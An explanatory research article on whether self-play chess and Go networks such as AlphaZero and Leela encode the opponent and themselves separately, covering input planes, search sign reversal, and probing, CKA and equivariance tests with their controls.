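# Probing game-playing agents for separate representations of self and opponent

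## How does a self-play agent take in the two players?

In self-play, a game-playing agent trains by playing against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it started from random play, given only the rules of chess. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and the finished system lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. The same algorithm, trained separately for each game, also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that uses the same approach.

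A self-play agent trains only against a copy of itself. By the end of training, its neural network might represent the opponent as a separate party, or it might only have a way of judging positions that it applies to either player by switching perspective. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, have tools that can help investigate this. But the designers supply some facts about the two players directly, and researchers have to set those aside before concluding that the network learned anything about them.

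### The training loop

AlphaZero has a single neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each possible move. The value is the expected result for the side to move (the player whose turn it is), from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

Around the network sits a search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out lines of play. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves down a growing tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. There the search calls the network, and it carries the resulting value back up the path to update its estimate of every move along the way. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a detailed account of a small AlphaZero-style system, gives the rule for picking a move on the way down. In position s, the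 search takes the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √max(1, N(s)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the move's estimated value so far, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the probability the policy gives the move, the Ns are visit counts, and c is a constant (1.5 in Braun's system). The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well. The second is larger for moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move is visited more.

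McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained such a network for a million steps in order to study it. Their self-play games used 800 simulations for every move. Some random noise in the policy, and some randomness in choosing the first thirty moves, kept the games from all looking alike. The positions went into a buffer that held the latest million, and each training step drew a batch of 4,096 from it and adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

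(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value v towards z, the actual result of the game. The second pulls the policy p towards π, the share of search visits each move received, and the third keeps the parameters small. Every 1,000 steps, a newer network replaced the one generating games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same loop for Leela, in which search chooses the moves of the self-play games, the policy learns from the visit counts, and the value learns from the results.

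AlphaZero uses the same network for both sides of each game and trains it on both sides' positions. Braun's system, for instance, stores each position with the result from the perspective of the side to move. If White won, the positions with White to move count as wins and the positions with Black to move count as losses, and one set of parameters has to fit them all. Other versions of self-play, unlike AlphaZero, draw opponents from a stock of old policies, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, recommends to keep the learner from adapting too narrowly.

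### What the network receives

A position enters the network as a stack of 8×8 grids called planes, with one number for each square. In AlphaZero's chess version, six planes mark the pieces of the side to move, one plane for each kind of piece, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. Six more planes do the same for the other side, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, 112 in all. Seven more planes bring the total to 119. They give the colour of the side to move, each side's castling rights, the number of moves played, and the number of moves without a capture or pawn move (for the drawing rule). Silver and colleagues call the current player P1 and the opponent P2 in their list of these inputs.

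Leela Chess Zero's input differs in small ways. The project's own page gives a total of 112 planes, which *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) breaks down into thirteen for each of eight boards and eight for everything else. Newer Leela networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and take in much the same information square by square. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a design in which each of the 64 squares has its own list of 112 numbers.

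The program that prepares the input also orients the board towards the side to move. According to McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero's version flips the position both horizontally and vertically when Black is to play, which gives the view of a person sitting on Black's side. Judging by the code of lczerolens, a software library for studying Leela's networks, Leela's version flips only the ranks, which produces a mirror image rather than a rotation.

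Take an endgame with four pieces. White has a king on g1 and a rook on a1. Black has a king on g8 and a pawn on f7. Applying the two rules by hand gives these planes:

| Plane | White to move (both systems) | Black to move (Leela) | Black to move (AlphaZero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own king | g1 | g1 | b1 |
| Own rook | a1 | empty | empty |
| Own pawn | empty | f2 | c2 |
| Opponent's king | g8 | g8 | b8 |
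| Opponent's rook | empty | a8 | h8 |
| Opponent's pawn | f7 | empty | empty |
| Colour to play | White | Black | Black |

The position is the same in each column. Only the side to move changes, which changes the label and square the network receives for every piece. The policy uses the same flipped board, so if Black wants to push the pawn from f7 to f5, Leela's network outputs f2 to f4, as it would for a white pawn on f2.

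Now set up a different endgame, with a white king on g1 and a white pawn on f2 against a black king on g8 and a black rook on a8, and let White move. With no earlier positions supplied, the pieces produce the same planes in Leela as in the table's third column. Only the colour plane tells the two cases apart. Whatever Leela's network has learned about playing a king and pawn against a rook, it can therefore apply to either colour without learning it twice. (AlphaZero's rotation lets a little more colour through. At the start of a game Black's king arrives on d1 and Black's queen on e1, the reverse of White's.)

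The designers of a chess network divide the pieces in its input into "own" and "opponent's", so a researcher who finds that division in the later layers has found something that was already in the input.

No input plane gives the opponent's name, strength or type, and none marks the side to move as the network itself. Only the record of past positions could reveal a player's identity. The eight successive boards in the input contain seven moves, four by the opponent and three by the side to move. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* notes that the "player" is the same side on all eight boards. McGrath and colleagues call the gain in strength from this record marginal.

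It is less obvious why the move history should help at all, since the current board, the castling rights and the counters cover nearly everything the rules depend on. A reply to Hoffmann in *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, quotes an explanation from David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo. Wu says the past moves in the training games came from a search far stronger than the bare network, so they are evidence of where good play was heading, and the network can learn to continue in that direction. If he is right, the history does contain information about the players, namely that they search well, but in self-play this is equally true of both.

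### What search does with the opponent's turn

Search calls the same network at White's turns and at Black's. Because the value always refers to the side to move, the search has to reverse its sign at every ply (a single move by one side) on the way back up the tree. Chess is zero-sum, so a position worth +0.9 to Black is worth −0.9 to White. In its plainest form the rule is

V(s) = max over moves a of −V(s after a)

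which programmers call negamax. Optimal play in such games satisfies an equation of this form once every value is from the viewpoint of the player to move, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out. AlphaZero's search averages over the positions it has visited where negamax takes a strict maximum, but it needs the reversal just the same.

In the four-piece endgame, suppose the search tries the rook check on a8. It is now Black's turn, so the program rotates the board and labels Black's king and pawn as "own". If the network returns a value of −0.9, the search flips the sign and credits +0.9 to White's rook move. To look further, the search selects Black's replies by the same rule as before, using the same network's policy, so the simulated Black player is AlphaZero with the black pieces.

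The algorithm thus makes the engine as a whole model its opponent as itself, which we can establish without looking inside the network. *Reinforcement Learning* similarly says that the agent uses its own policy for the opponent, with the roles reversed. This presumably also held in the match against Stockfish, since Silver and colleagues describe each search as a series of simulated games of self-play and mention no other arrangement for outside opponents. AlphaZero would therefore have prepared for Stockfish's replies by working out what it would play in Stockfish's position.

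In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) removed the assumption that the opponent plays by the agent's own policy. They trained programs only to beat KataGo, which itself learned by self-play. They note that an agent in ordinary self-play is right to use its own policy for the other side, because it really is playing itself. Their adversary was playing KataGo, so they changed its search to consult KataGo's network at KataGo's turns. One version took KataGo's replies straight from its policy. Another took more compute because it reran KataGo's entire search each time. Against a KataGo that searched only 8 positions per move, one of their adversaries won 88% of games with the full-search version and 15% with the policy-only version. Only the opponent model differed, and the experimenters could replace it directly because it was part of the search.

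### Inside a single evaluation

In a single evaluation, the network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value, with no tree search or alternating turns. A good value for the rook endgame still depends on what Black can do next, so the computation probably has to reflect Black's replies somehow. It could use the same features for these replies as for the player's own moves, or separate ones. The sign reversal in the search doesn't show which, because it happens outside the network, after the evaluation.

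KataGo's network has an extra output that predicts the opponent's next move. According to Wang and colleagues, the program doesn't use this output when it plays, and the output exists only because the additional target speeds up learning. A researcher who found the opponent's reply among such a network's internal features would again be finding something the designers had asked for, this time through the training targets.

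To study the inside of a network, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes in its internal layers for a given input. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 16,384 of them at the end of each of its 20 main layers. A linear probe is a simple linear model trained to use the activations to predict a property of the position, such as whether the side to move still has both bishops. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with those from another input to see whether the output depends on them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to Leela without its search.

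### Why the question matters

The question matters because a system that trains against itself has to anticipate an opponent that is itself, so perhaps it cannot become strong without acquiring a model of itself. If so, developers would need a method other than self-play to train a game-playing system that has no knowledge of its own nature, such as that it is a program, that someone is training it, or that copies of it exist.

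The suspicion has some merit, because the network learns something about its own play. Its value output is trained on the results of games that the system played against itself, and those results depend on how well the system plays as well as on the position. If the system often fails to win won rook endgames at some stage of training, the value that best fits the data for such an endgame is below +1.

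Nothing in AlphaZero's training data marks the play as the network's own. Suppose someone saved every position, visit count and result from its training and used them, in the same order, to train a second network from the same starting parameters. The second network would end up with the same parameters without ever having played a game, and so with the same internal model of the player, if there is one. In both cases that player is the first network, so only the first network would be modeling itself, but no probe could find a difference between the two. A network can therefore anticipate a player that happens to be itself without representing that player as itself, and the training loop gives a direct reason to expect only the anticipation.

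## What would count as a separate representation of the opponent?

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a chess network that becomes active whenever an enemy knight attacks two pieces at once. The feature carries information about the opponent's pieces but none about the player, because it would respond the same way whether the knight belonged to a beginner, a grandmaster or a copy of the network. "Representing the opponent" could mean having features like this one, or it could require more, such as information about the player.

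### Four possibilities

In role encoding, the network has features for "side to move" and "other side", regardless of who is playing. One feature might stand for "my knight attacks a queen" and another for "your knight attacks a queen". The two should vary independently, and a researcher should be able to alter one without changing the other. The input planes already separate the two sides' pieces, so some role encoding is close to guaranteed. It is less clear whether a self-play network has anything beyond this.

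In a mirrored encoding, the network represents the opponent's prospects with the same features it uses for its own, but with the sign or perspective reversed. If the sign is reversed, a single direction in the activations runs from "good for me" to "good for you". If the perspective is reversed, the network uses the same method to find possible captures, for example, for both sides, treating the opponent's pieces as if the board were turned around. A fixed transformation should then turn the features for its own threats into those for the opponent's, and a transformation fitted on forks should also work on pins.

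In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built the reversed perspective into their agents. The agents move around a grid, and each has a goal that the other cannot see. An agent's network takes in the grid, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other agent's goal. To choose a move, the agent runs the network from its own position. To interpret the other agent's last move, it runs the same weights with the two positions and the two goals exchanged, and adjusts its estimate of the other's goal until that move looks likely. One baseline instead has a second network, with its own weights, that learns only to predict the other agent. AlphaZero's network has neither arrangement built in, so it would have to learn whichever one it uses.

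In opponent-specific encoding, an internal variable changes with who the opponent is while the position stays the same. Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, could be tested for this because its inputs include the ratings of both the player to move and the opponent, along with the position. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) changed the ratings while holding the position and the weights fixed. In positions selected because a higher rating improves the predicted move, Maia-2 picked the best move 14% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time at 1800 to 1999. Yet linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy and hardly varied with the rating. A researcher who compared only those concepts can therefore miss a change of player that greatly alters the moves. The experiment doesn't isolate the opponent's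 effect, because it always set the two ratings equal. Isolating it would require fixing the mover's rating and changing only the opponent's.

A self-representation is an internal variable that stands for the system itself as the one choosing the moves. A feature for "side to move" isn't enough, because Leela computes its usual features for the side to move even when someone uses it to analyse a game between two people. A self-representation would have to differ depending on whether the system or someone else is choosing the move in the same position. That difference might only reflect the player's strength, so the variable would also have to distinguish the system from another equally strong player.

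The table shows how a variable of each kind should respond if a researcher makes one change at a time.

| | The two sides exchange positions | A different opponent plays | A different player chooses for the side to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role encoding | "Mine" and "yours" features trade values | No change | No change |
| Mirrored encoding | The shared feature reverses | No change | No change |
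| Opponent-specific encoding | No change | Changes | No change |
| Self-representation | No change | No change | Changes |

A network can have more than one of these. At a single layer, it can represent a given quantity with separate role features, which store two numbers, or with a sign-reversed feature, which stores one, but not both. It can still treat different quantities differently, for example by storing material as a difference and pins separately for each side. It could also use mirrored features for both sides' threats while keeping an estimate of this particular opponent's strength. A self-representation could accompany any of the others, but none of them implies it.

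### Why a probe for the opponent's evaluation fails

The obvious experiment, training one probe for the network's own evaluation and another for the opponent's, can't show whether the network represents the opponent separately. Both probes will succeed for a reason unrelated to how the network treats opponents.

Let h be the network's activations in some position and v the value for the side to move. A linear probe with weights w and a constant b predicts v as w·h + b. Chess is zero-sum, so the opponent's value is −v. Now reverse the sign of every weight and of the constant, and use the result to predict the opponent's value. Its squared error is

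(−v − (−w·h − b))² = (v − (w·h + b))²

which is the error of the original probe, on every position. Training the second probe from scratch makes no difference. The probes of McGrath and colleagues also carry a penalty on the size of the weights, but reversing signs leaves sizes alone, so the negative of the best probe for v is still the best probe for −v. The same holds for a yes/no probe that outputs a probability, because the probability of "no" comes from the same weights with their signs reversed.

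In a zero-sum game, the opponent's evaluation is the negative of the side to move's, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with the same accuracy. This is true whether or not the network has separate machinery for the opponent. Steering can't settle the question either, because pushing the activations along the probe's direction w raises one player's predicted value and lowers the other's by the same amount by definition.

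Many newer networks, including Leela's and Braun's, replace the single value with the probabilities that the side to move wins, draws or loses. These add no separate information about the opponent, because a win for one player is a loss for the other. If the side to move has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the opponent has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so a researcher can turn three probes for one player into three for the other by relabelling them. The three probabilities do distinguish a sharp position from a quiet one. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same value as the first set, +0.5, but with a greater chance of a draw. That chance is still the same for both players.

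Any concept defined as a difference between the two sides has this problem. McGrath and colleagues focus on such differences for the concepts they take from Stockfish, so "threats", for instance, means one side's threats minus the other's. Fully cooperative games have the same problem. In one of the games that Raileanu and colleagues use, both players receive the same reward, so their values are equal and a single probe works for both without reversing the sign.

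The derivation covers the opponent's actual prospects but not its estimate of them. Two different programs can give different estimates of who is winning, so one program's estimate doesn't determine the other's. In self-play the opponent is the same network, so this difference disappears too.

### Quantities that can vary separately

To get further, a researcher needs a fact about each player that leaves the corresponding fact about the other open. Threats are like this. McGrath and colleagues define many of their other concepts once for each side, including whether a side can capture the enemy queen. All four combinations can occur:

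| I can capture your queen | You can capture my queen | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +1 |
| No | Yes | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |

A position in which two queens face each other along an open file is an example of the third row. If the network represented only the difference, no probe could distinguish the third row from the fourth.

High accuracy is still not enough to show separate encoding. Suppose the four cases are equally common and the network encodes only the difference. A probe for "I can capture your queen" can predict yes when the difference is +1 and no otherwise. It will be wrong only in the third row, so its accuracy will be 75%. A cleaner comparison uses only positions in which both answers agree. On those positions, the probe stays at 50% if the network encodes only the difference, but can do better if the network has separate features.

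Success on those positions would rule out a purely sign-reversed encoding of queen captures, but not a reversed perspective, in which the network applies one method twice and stores two results. It would also not be very surprising, since the input includes both sides' pieces and a probe might recover some simple threats from it. A more demanding example from the same list is a mate threat, which McGrath and colleagues define as the opponent's ability to give checkmate in one move if the side to move passed. The side to move may or may not have a checkmate of its own, and the input planes encode neither fact directly.

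### An opponent that never changes

Threats can distinguish the agent's role from the opponent's, but a given threat is the same whoever is playing that role. A network trained purely by self-play arguably should not encode anything specific to a particular opponent, because its training data contains only games against itself.

Write s for the position, k for the identity of the opponent and z for the result of the game. Training pushes the value output towards the average result in positions like s. If the network also knew k, it could predict the average result against that particular opponent. Under AlphaZero's squared error, this knowledge would reduce the loss by an average of

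E[(E[z | s, k] − E[z | s])²]

where E stands for an average. Take an endgame that strong defenders always hold, for a result of 0, and weak ones lose often enough that the average is +0.6. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, a network that can't tell them apart does best to predict 0.3. It is then off by 0.3 in each case, and knowing the opponent would save 0.3², or 0.09. If there is only one opponent, the two averages inside the formula are equal and the saving is zero.

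AlphaZero is very near this limit. According to Silver and colleagues, it always generates games with its latest parameters, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the best network so far until a newer one beat it by a margin of 55%. In both systems, the same network plays both sides. The policy output has even less to gain from representing the opponent separately, because the search also uses one policy for both players. The penalty on large parameters slightly discourages parts of the network that don't improve the predictions.

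The same reasoning applies to the player's own identity. "The one choosing is me" would be true in every training position, and a variable that never changes is equivalent to a constant. For some networks, the statement would be false. According to Jenner and colleagues, the Leela network they studied learned from searches by an earlier model and never generated its own training data, much like the second network in the thought experiment about saved games.

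### Could the opponent's identity get in anyway?

The argument shows that encoding the opponent brings no benefit if the opponent is constant. In practice, the opponent might vary slightly, and a network might encode it even without benefiting from doing so.

One possible source of information about the opponent is the record of past positions. Braun's system takes in the last eight moves, four by each player. Human players have recognisable styles. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) trained a separate move predictor for each of 400 players, then identified players by which predictor best matched their moves. With 100 full games, this was right 98% of the time. With ten games that each had the first thirty moves removed (counting both sides), it was right 11% of the time, against 0.25% for guessing. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), a model given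 100 games without their openings picked the right player out of 2,844 in 86% of cases.

Four moves provide far less evidence. A personal predictor in the 2020 work might get 55% of its own player's moves right and 50% of another player's. If two players are equally likely to have made the moves, and all four match the first player's predictor, each match multiplies the odds in that player's favor by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. Together, the four matches raise the probability from 50% to only 59%. A large difference in strength would show faster, since one terrible move can reveal a beginner, but two copies of the same network have no such difference.

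Jenner and colleagues altered the past positions in Leela's input. This usually had little effect on the output, but sometimes changed it a lot, for reasons they couldn't identify. They then fine-tuned the network to ignore the history and found that it played as well as before. This is weak evidence that the history held nothing useful about opponents, because they measured strength on puzzles and in games against the original network, where recognising an unusual opponent would not have helped. Without the history, the fine-tuned network receives the same input for a given position whoever is playing, so it computes the same activations and cannot encode anything specific to a particular opponent. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also uses this version, so neither study could have found such an encoding.

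Training against old copies of the network is a more serious exception. In the self-play scheme of *BRExIt* (2022), the training program saves a copy of the agent after every game and draws the next opponent at random from all saved copies. Early copies are weaker, so the opponent's identity affects the result and the saving in the formula is above zero. AlphaZero's buffer also mixes games from different stages of training, but both players in each game come from the same stage. A network trained this way might gain a little from estimating the players' shared strength, which would not require it to distinguish itself from the opponent.

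Finally, networks can carry information that they have no use for. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a language model on the written moves of human games, then trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the trained network and 69.3% accurate on a network of the same size with random weights, because random processing preserves some traces of skill in the moves. The increase from training fits the argument, since human players vary and knowing their skill helps to predict the next move. But the 69.3% shows that a probe can succeed even when training gave the network no reason to encode the information. A probe used as evidence of opponent-specific encoding in a self-play network would need to beat that kind of baseline.

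### Hidden cards

The argument from a constant opponent has much less force in card games, because an opponent who never changes still gets a new hand in every deal. To estimate that hand, a player can combine what the deal allows with what the opponent has done:

P(hand | actions) ∝ P(hand) · P(actions | hand)

The last factor depends on how the opponent plays. In self-play, the opponent's way of playing is nearly constant over short stretches of training, so the network can store it in its weights. The opponent's hand varies, so the network has to infer it during the game, in its activations. Chess has no counterpart to the hidden hand, since both players see every piece and both want to win.

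An estimate of the opponent's hidden hand would be a separate representation of something about the opponent. A mirrored estimate would be hard to arrange, because the player sees its own cards but has to infer the opponent's. The estimate would not be opponent-specific in the table's sense, though, because it changes with the cards, and two different opponents who held the same cards and made the same moves could produce the same estimate.

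Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, looked for an estimate of the opponent's hand in an agent that plays Indian Rummy, in which each player holds thirteen cards. The agent first learned to copy one rule-based player and then trained against two other fixed ones, so this was not pure self-play. A linear probe on the network's activations ranked the cards by how likely the opponent was to hold them. Its top thirteen included 47% of the opponent's actual hand, compared with 37% when all unseen cards were treated as equally likely. Part of this difference may come directly from the network's input, which lists the cards the opponent has picked up from the open pile. Those cards are likely to be in the opponent's hand, and Mohan does not compare the result with a probe on the input itself.

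How much such estimates help an agent depends on what it can already see. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) gave agents a separate module that predicts where an opponent is heading as the two compete for food on a partly hidden map. After training, they blanked out the module's predictions. On the map with scattered food, agents relied on the predictions less as visibility improved. On the map with dense food, agents kept their advantage without the predictions, which suggests that the module had mainly helped there by making training more stable.

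Hidden information also gives a player a reason to track its own habits. A poker player who bets only with strong cards reveals their strength by betting, so the right move with one hand depends on what the player would have done with other hands. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in such games can benefit from reasoning about their own policies as well as their opponents', whereas in chess and Go it is usually enough to reason about individual moves. Unlike AlphaZero, a self-play poker agent therefore has a use for information about its own policy, though it could store this information in its weights without any variable that marks the policy as its own.

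## Which tests can tell the possibilities apart?

Before looking inside a network, a researcher can work out what result each kind of encoding predicts for each test, and keep only the tests where the predictions differ. Threats are convenient to study because they can vary separately for the two players. Let a be the total strength of the threats made by the side to move, and b the total strength of the opponent's threats. Stockfish's evaluation code calculates a threat score for each side, so it is easy to label many positions.

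### One probe for each side's threats

The researcher trains two linear probes on the same layer, one to predict a and one to predict b. Each probe predicts its concept c as ĉ = w·h + w₀, where h again stands for the activations. To choose the weights, McGrath and colleagues minimise

average of (c − ĉ)² + λ(|w₀| + |w₁| + |w₂| + …)

over about 100,000 positions. The second term drives most of the weights to zero, and λ controls how strongly. They then score each probe on 30,000 other positions with

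R² = 1 − [sum of (c − ĉ)²] / [sum of (c − c̄)²]

where c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

Suppose that a and b are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the layer holds only the difference a − b. The difference has a variance of 2, and its covariance with a is 1. The best prediction of a is therefore half the difference, with an R² of 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5. The best prediction of b is minus half the difference, also with an R² of 0.5, so the two probes have opposite weights. A probe for a − b has an R² of 1. If the layer holds a and b as two separate numbers, all three probes have an R² of 1.

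In real games, a and b are probably not independent. Open positions tend to give both players threats, which makes the correlation r between a and b positive. A player under attack may have no time to make threats, which makes it negative. The variance of a − b is then 2(1 − r) and its covariance with a is 1 − r, so the R² for a (and for b) becomes

(1 − r)² / (2(1 − r)) = (1 − r)/2

This is 0.2 at r = 0.6 and 0.8 at r = −0.6. When the correlation is negative, a researcher could easily mistake a layer that holds one number for one that holds two slightly noisy numbers.

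Probing for the sum a + b avoids this mistake. When a and b have equal variances, their sum and difference are uncorrelated whatever r is, so a probe for the sum scores 0 on a layer that holds only the difference.

| What the layer holds | R² for a | R² for b | R² for a − b | R² for a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a − b (a and b independent) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Only a − b (correlation r) | (1 − r)/2 | (1 − r)/2 | 1 | 0 |
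| a and b separately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real layers will often fall in between. If a probe recovers the difference exactly and the sum with an R² of q, the R² for a is (1 − r)/2 + q(1 + r)/2. For independent threats (r = 0) and q = 0.4, that is 0.7.

Unequal variances cause a different error. If threats by the side to move have four times the variance of the opponent's, and the two are independent, a layer that holds only the difference will score 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. The network would seem to track mostly its own threats, although the layer stores one number in which both sides' threats count equally. The sum is now also correlated with the difference, so the researcher has to remove from the sum whatever the difference predicts and probe for the remainder.

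The penalty on the weights can distort these scores too. Without it, any layer that scores 1 for a and for b must also score 1 for a − b, because subtracting one probe's weights from the other's gives a perfect probe for the difference. McGrath and colleagues' sparse probes could predict each side's piece count even from the raw input, but they could predict the difference between the counts only after the network had been trained. Presumably the difference needs more non-zero weights than either count does. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with several values of λ.

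Researchers can also compare the probes' directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity is −1 if a layer holds only the difference, but it need not be 0 if the features are separate. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained probes on a language model that plays chess and found that the weights for a piece were roughly the weights for its kind plus the weights for its colour. The directions for a white queen and a black queen therefore share a "queen" part. If a network represents threats in the same way, the directions for a and b will overlap even though it can vary the two independently.

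### Testing a probe on the other side

A researcher can also train a probe to predict one side's threats, a, and test it on the other's, b. If the layer holds only a − b, the probe outputs (a − b)/2, which has a correlation of −√((1 − r)/2) with b, where r is the correlation between a and b. If the layer has separate features, the probe outputs a, so the correlation is r. The two correlations are −0.71 and 0 when the threats are independent, and −0.45 and 0.6 when r = 0.6. When r = −0.6, they are −0.89 and −0.6, which the researcher might not be able to tell apart in noisy data. Selecting test positions in which a and b are uncorrelated avoids this problem.

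R² is a poor measure for this test because it makes both probes look like failures. With independent threats, it is −1.5 for the layer that holds the difference and −1 for the layer with separate features. The correlation shows that the probe on the difference layer works, but with its sign reversed.

Leela keeps a separate list of activations for each square, so a researcher could train a yes/no probe on the squares of the mover's own pieces to predict whether the opponent can capture the piece there, and then test it on the squares of the opponent's pieces. If the probe also picks out the pieces that the mover can capture, without a change of sign, the network probably uses one "under attack" feature for both players, as a mirrored encoding with a reversed perspective would.

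A probe can fail this test even if it ranks the pieces correctly. If the opponent's pieces have generally higher activations along the probe's direction, the probe will classify too many of them as attacked. The AUC is a better measure because shifting all the scores doesn't change it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked piece gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Pieces in the centre may be easier to attack whoever owns them, so a probe that only recognises central squares could also transfer well. Comparing attacked and safe pieces on the same square removes that explanation.

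If the network represents the opponent's threats by reversing perspective, a fixed transformation T should map the probe for each of the mover's threats to the probe for the same threat by the opponent. With 256 activations per square, T is a 256 × 256 matrix with 65,536 entries, but each pair of probes gives only 256 equations. Some T will therefore fit the probes for forks, pins and skewers perfectly in almost any network, so a fit is evidence of a reversed perspective only if T also works on kinds of threat that the researcher held back.

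### Comparing paired positions

A researcher can run the network on two versions of each position and compare all the activations, without choosing concepts in advance. The results depend heavily on which versions are used.

A researcher can swap the colours of all the pieces, flip the board top to bottom and give the move to the other colour. The player to move then has the same prospects as before but plays the other colour. Leela's network receives the same input except for the colour plane, so near-identical activations would show that it largely ignores colour, but not how it represents the opponent. For AlphaZero, the researcher has to rotate the board instead, because a top-to-bottom flip would give the network a left-to-right mirror image of the original.

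The other option is to exchange the roles by leaving the pieces where they are and giving the move to the other side. The researcher should omit the past positions, which would no longer fit, and skip any position in which the side to move is in check, because its king would be open to capture. To compare the two versions, the researcher also has to match the squares up again after the program flips the board. The two values need not be exact opposites, since having the move is usually an advantage.

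To compare the two sets of activations, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend for comparing layers and networks. It is high when positions that have similar activations in one set also have similar activations in the other. Let X be a table with one row of activations for each original position, and Y the same for the partners, with every column shifted to an average of zero. In its linear form,

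CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

CKA has a serious limitation here because rotating or reflecting either set of activations leaves it unchanged. If a layer holds only a − b, giving the move to the other side reverses the sign of every entry, and CKA is 1. If a layer has separate features for a and b, the features swap values, and CKA is again 1. CKA is also 1 for a layer that ignores whose turn it is. A low score is no easier to interpret. If a layer holds independent a and b separately but stores a at twice the scale, giving the move to the other side yields a CKA of 8/17, or 0.47, even though the layer has lost no information.

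A high CKA can also come from the input. When the move passes to the other side, the same ones and zeros go to different planes and squares, in the same way for every position. The two sets of raw inputs therefore already have a CKA of 1, before the network has computed anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, show how misleading such inherited similarity can be. They compared the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise and got a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for two trained networks with related tasks. Their correction starts from a table K of the similarities between every two inputs in a layer. They subtract the part that the same table for the raw inputs, K⁰, can predict:

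K − αK⁰

with α chosen by regression, and compare what is left. The scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which is the order one would expect.

A fitted map gives more information than a single similarity score. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a table of numbers M that turns a network's activations for an image into its activations for the flipped or rotated image. For a chess position x and its partner x′, the equation is

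h(x′) ≈ M h(x)

If M leaves the activations unchanged, they don't depend on whose turn it is. If M reverses the sign of the threat direction, the encoding of threats is mirrored in sign. If M swaps a direction for a with a direction for b, the layer has role features.

Lenc and Vedaldi point out that a map must exist whenever the activations preserve enough information to reconstruct the input. The existence of a map is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher should look for a simple one. A flexible map also overfits. In their experiments, ordinary least squares did badly at fitting a map with about a million parameters to 1,000 images, and a method that allowed only a few non-zero entries in each row of the map did much better. A full map for one of AlphaZero's layers would have 16,384², or about 268 million, parameters. Matching the board squares first and using the same map on each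 square reduces this to 65,536.

Exchanging a and b reverses a − b and preserves a + b. But a layer that holds only a − b could produce the same mixture of reversal and preservation, because it also holds facts that don't depend on the turn, such as the number of pieces on the board. The researcher therefore has to check what M does to the directions that the threat probes found. Lenc and Vedaldi also evaluate some of their maps by running the rest of the network on the result. The chess version would put M h(x) in place of h(x′), run the remaining layers and check whether the network outputs the right moves for x′.

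### Controls for probes and comparisons

A probe trained on the raw input shows how much of a concept the designers supplied. A probe trained on a network with random weights shows how much can still be decoded after processing without any learning, and in Karvonen's work on player skill that was a lot. A concept counts as learned only to the extent that a probe on the trained network outperforms both baselines.

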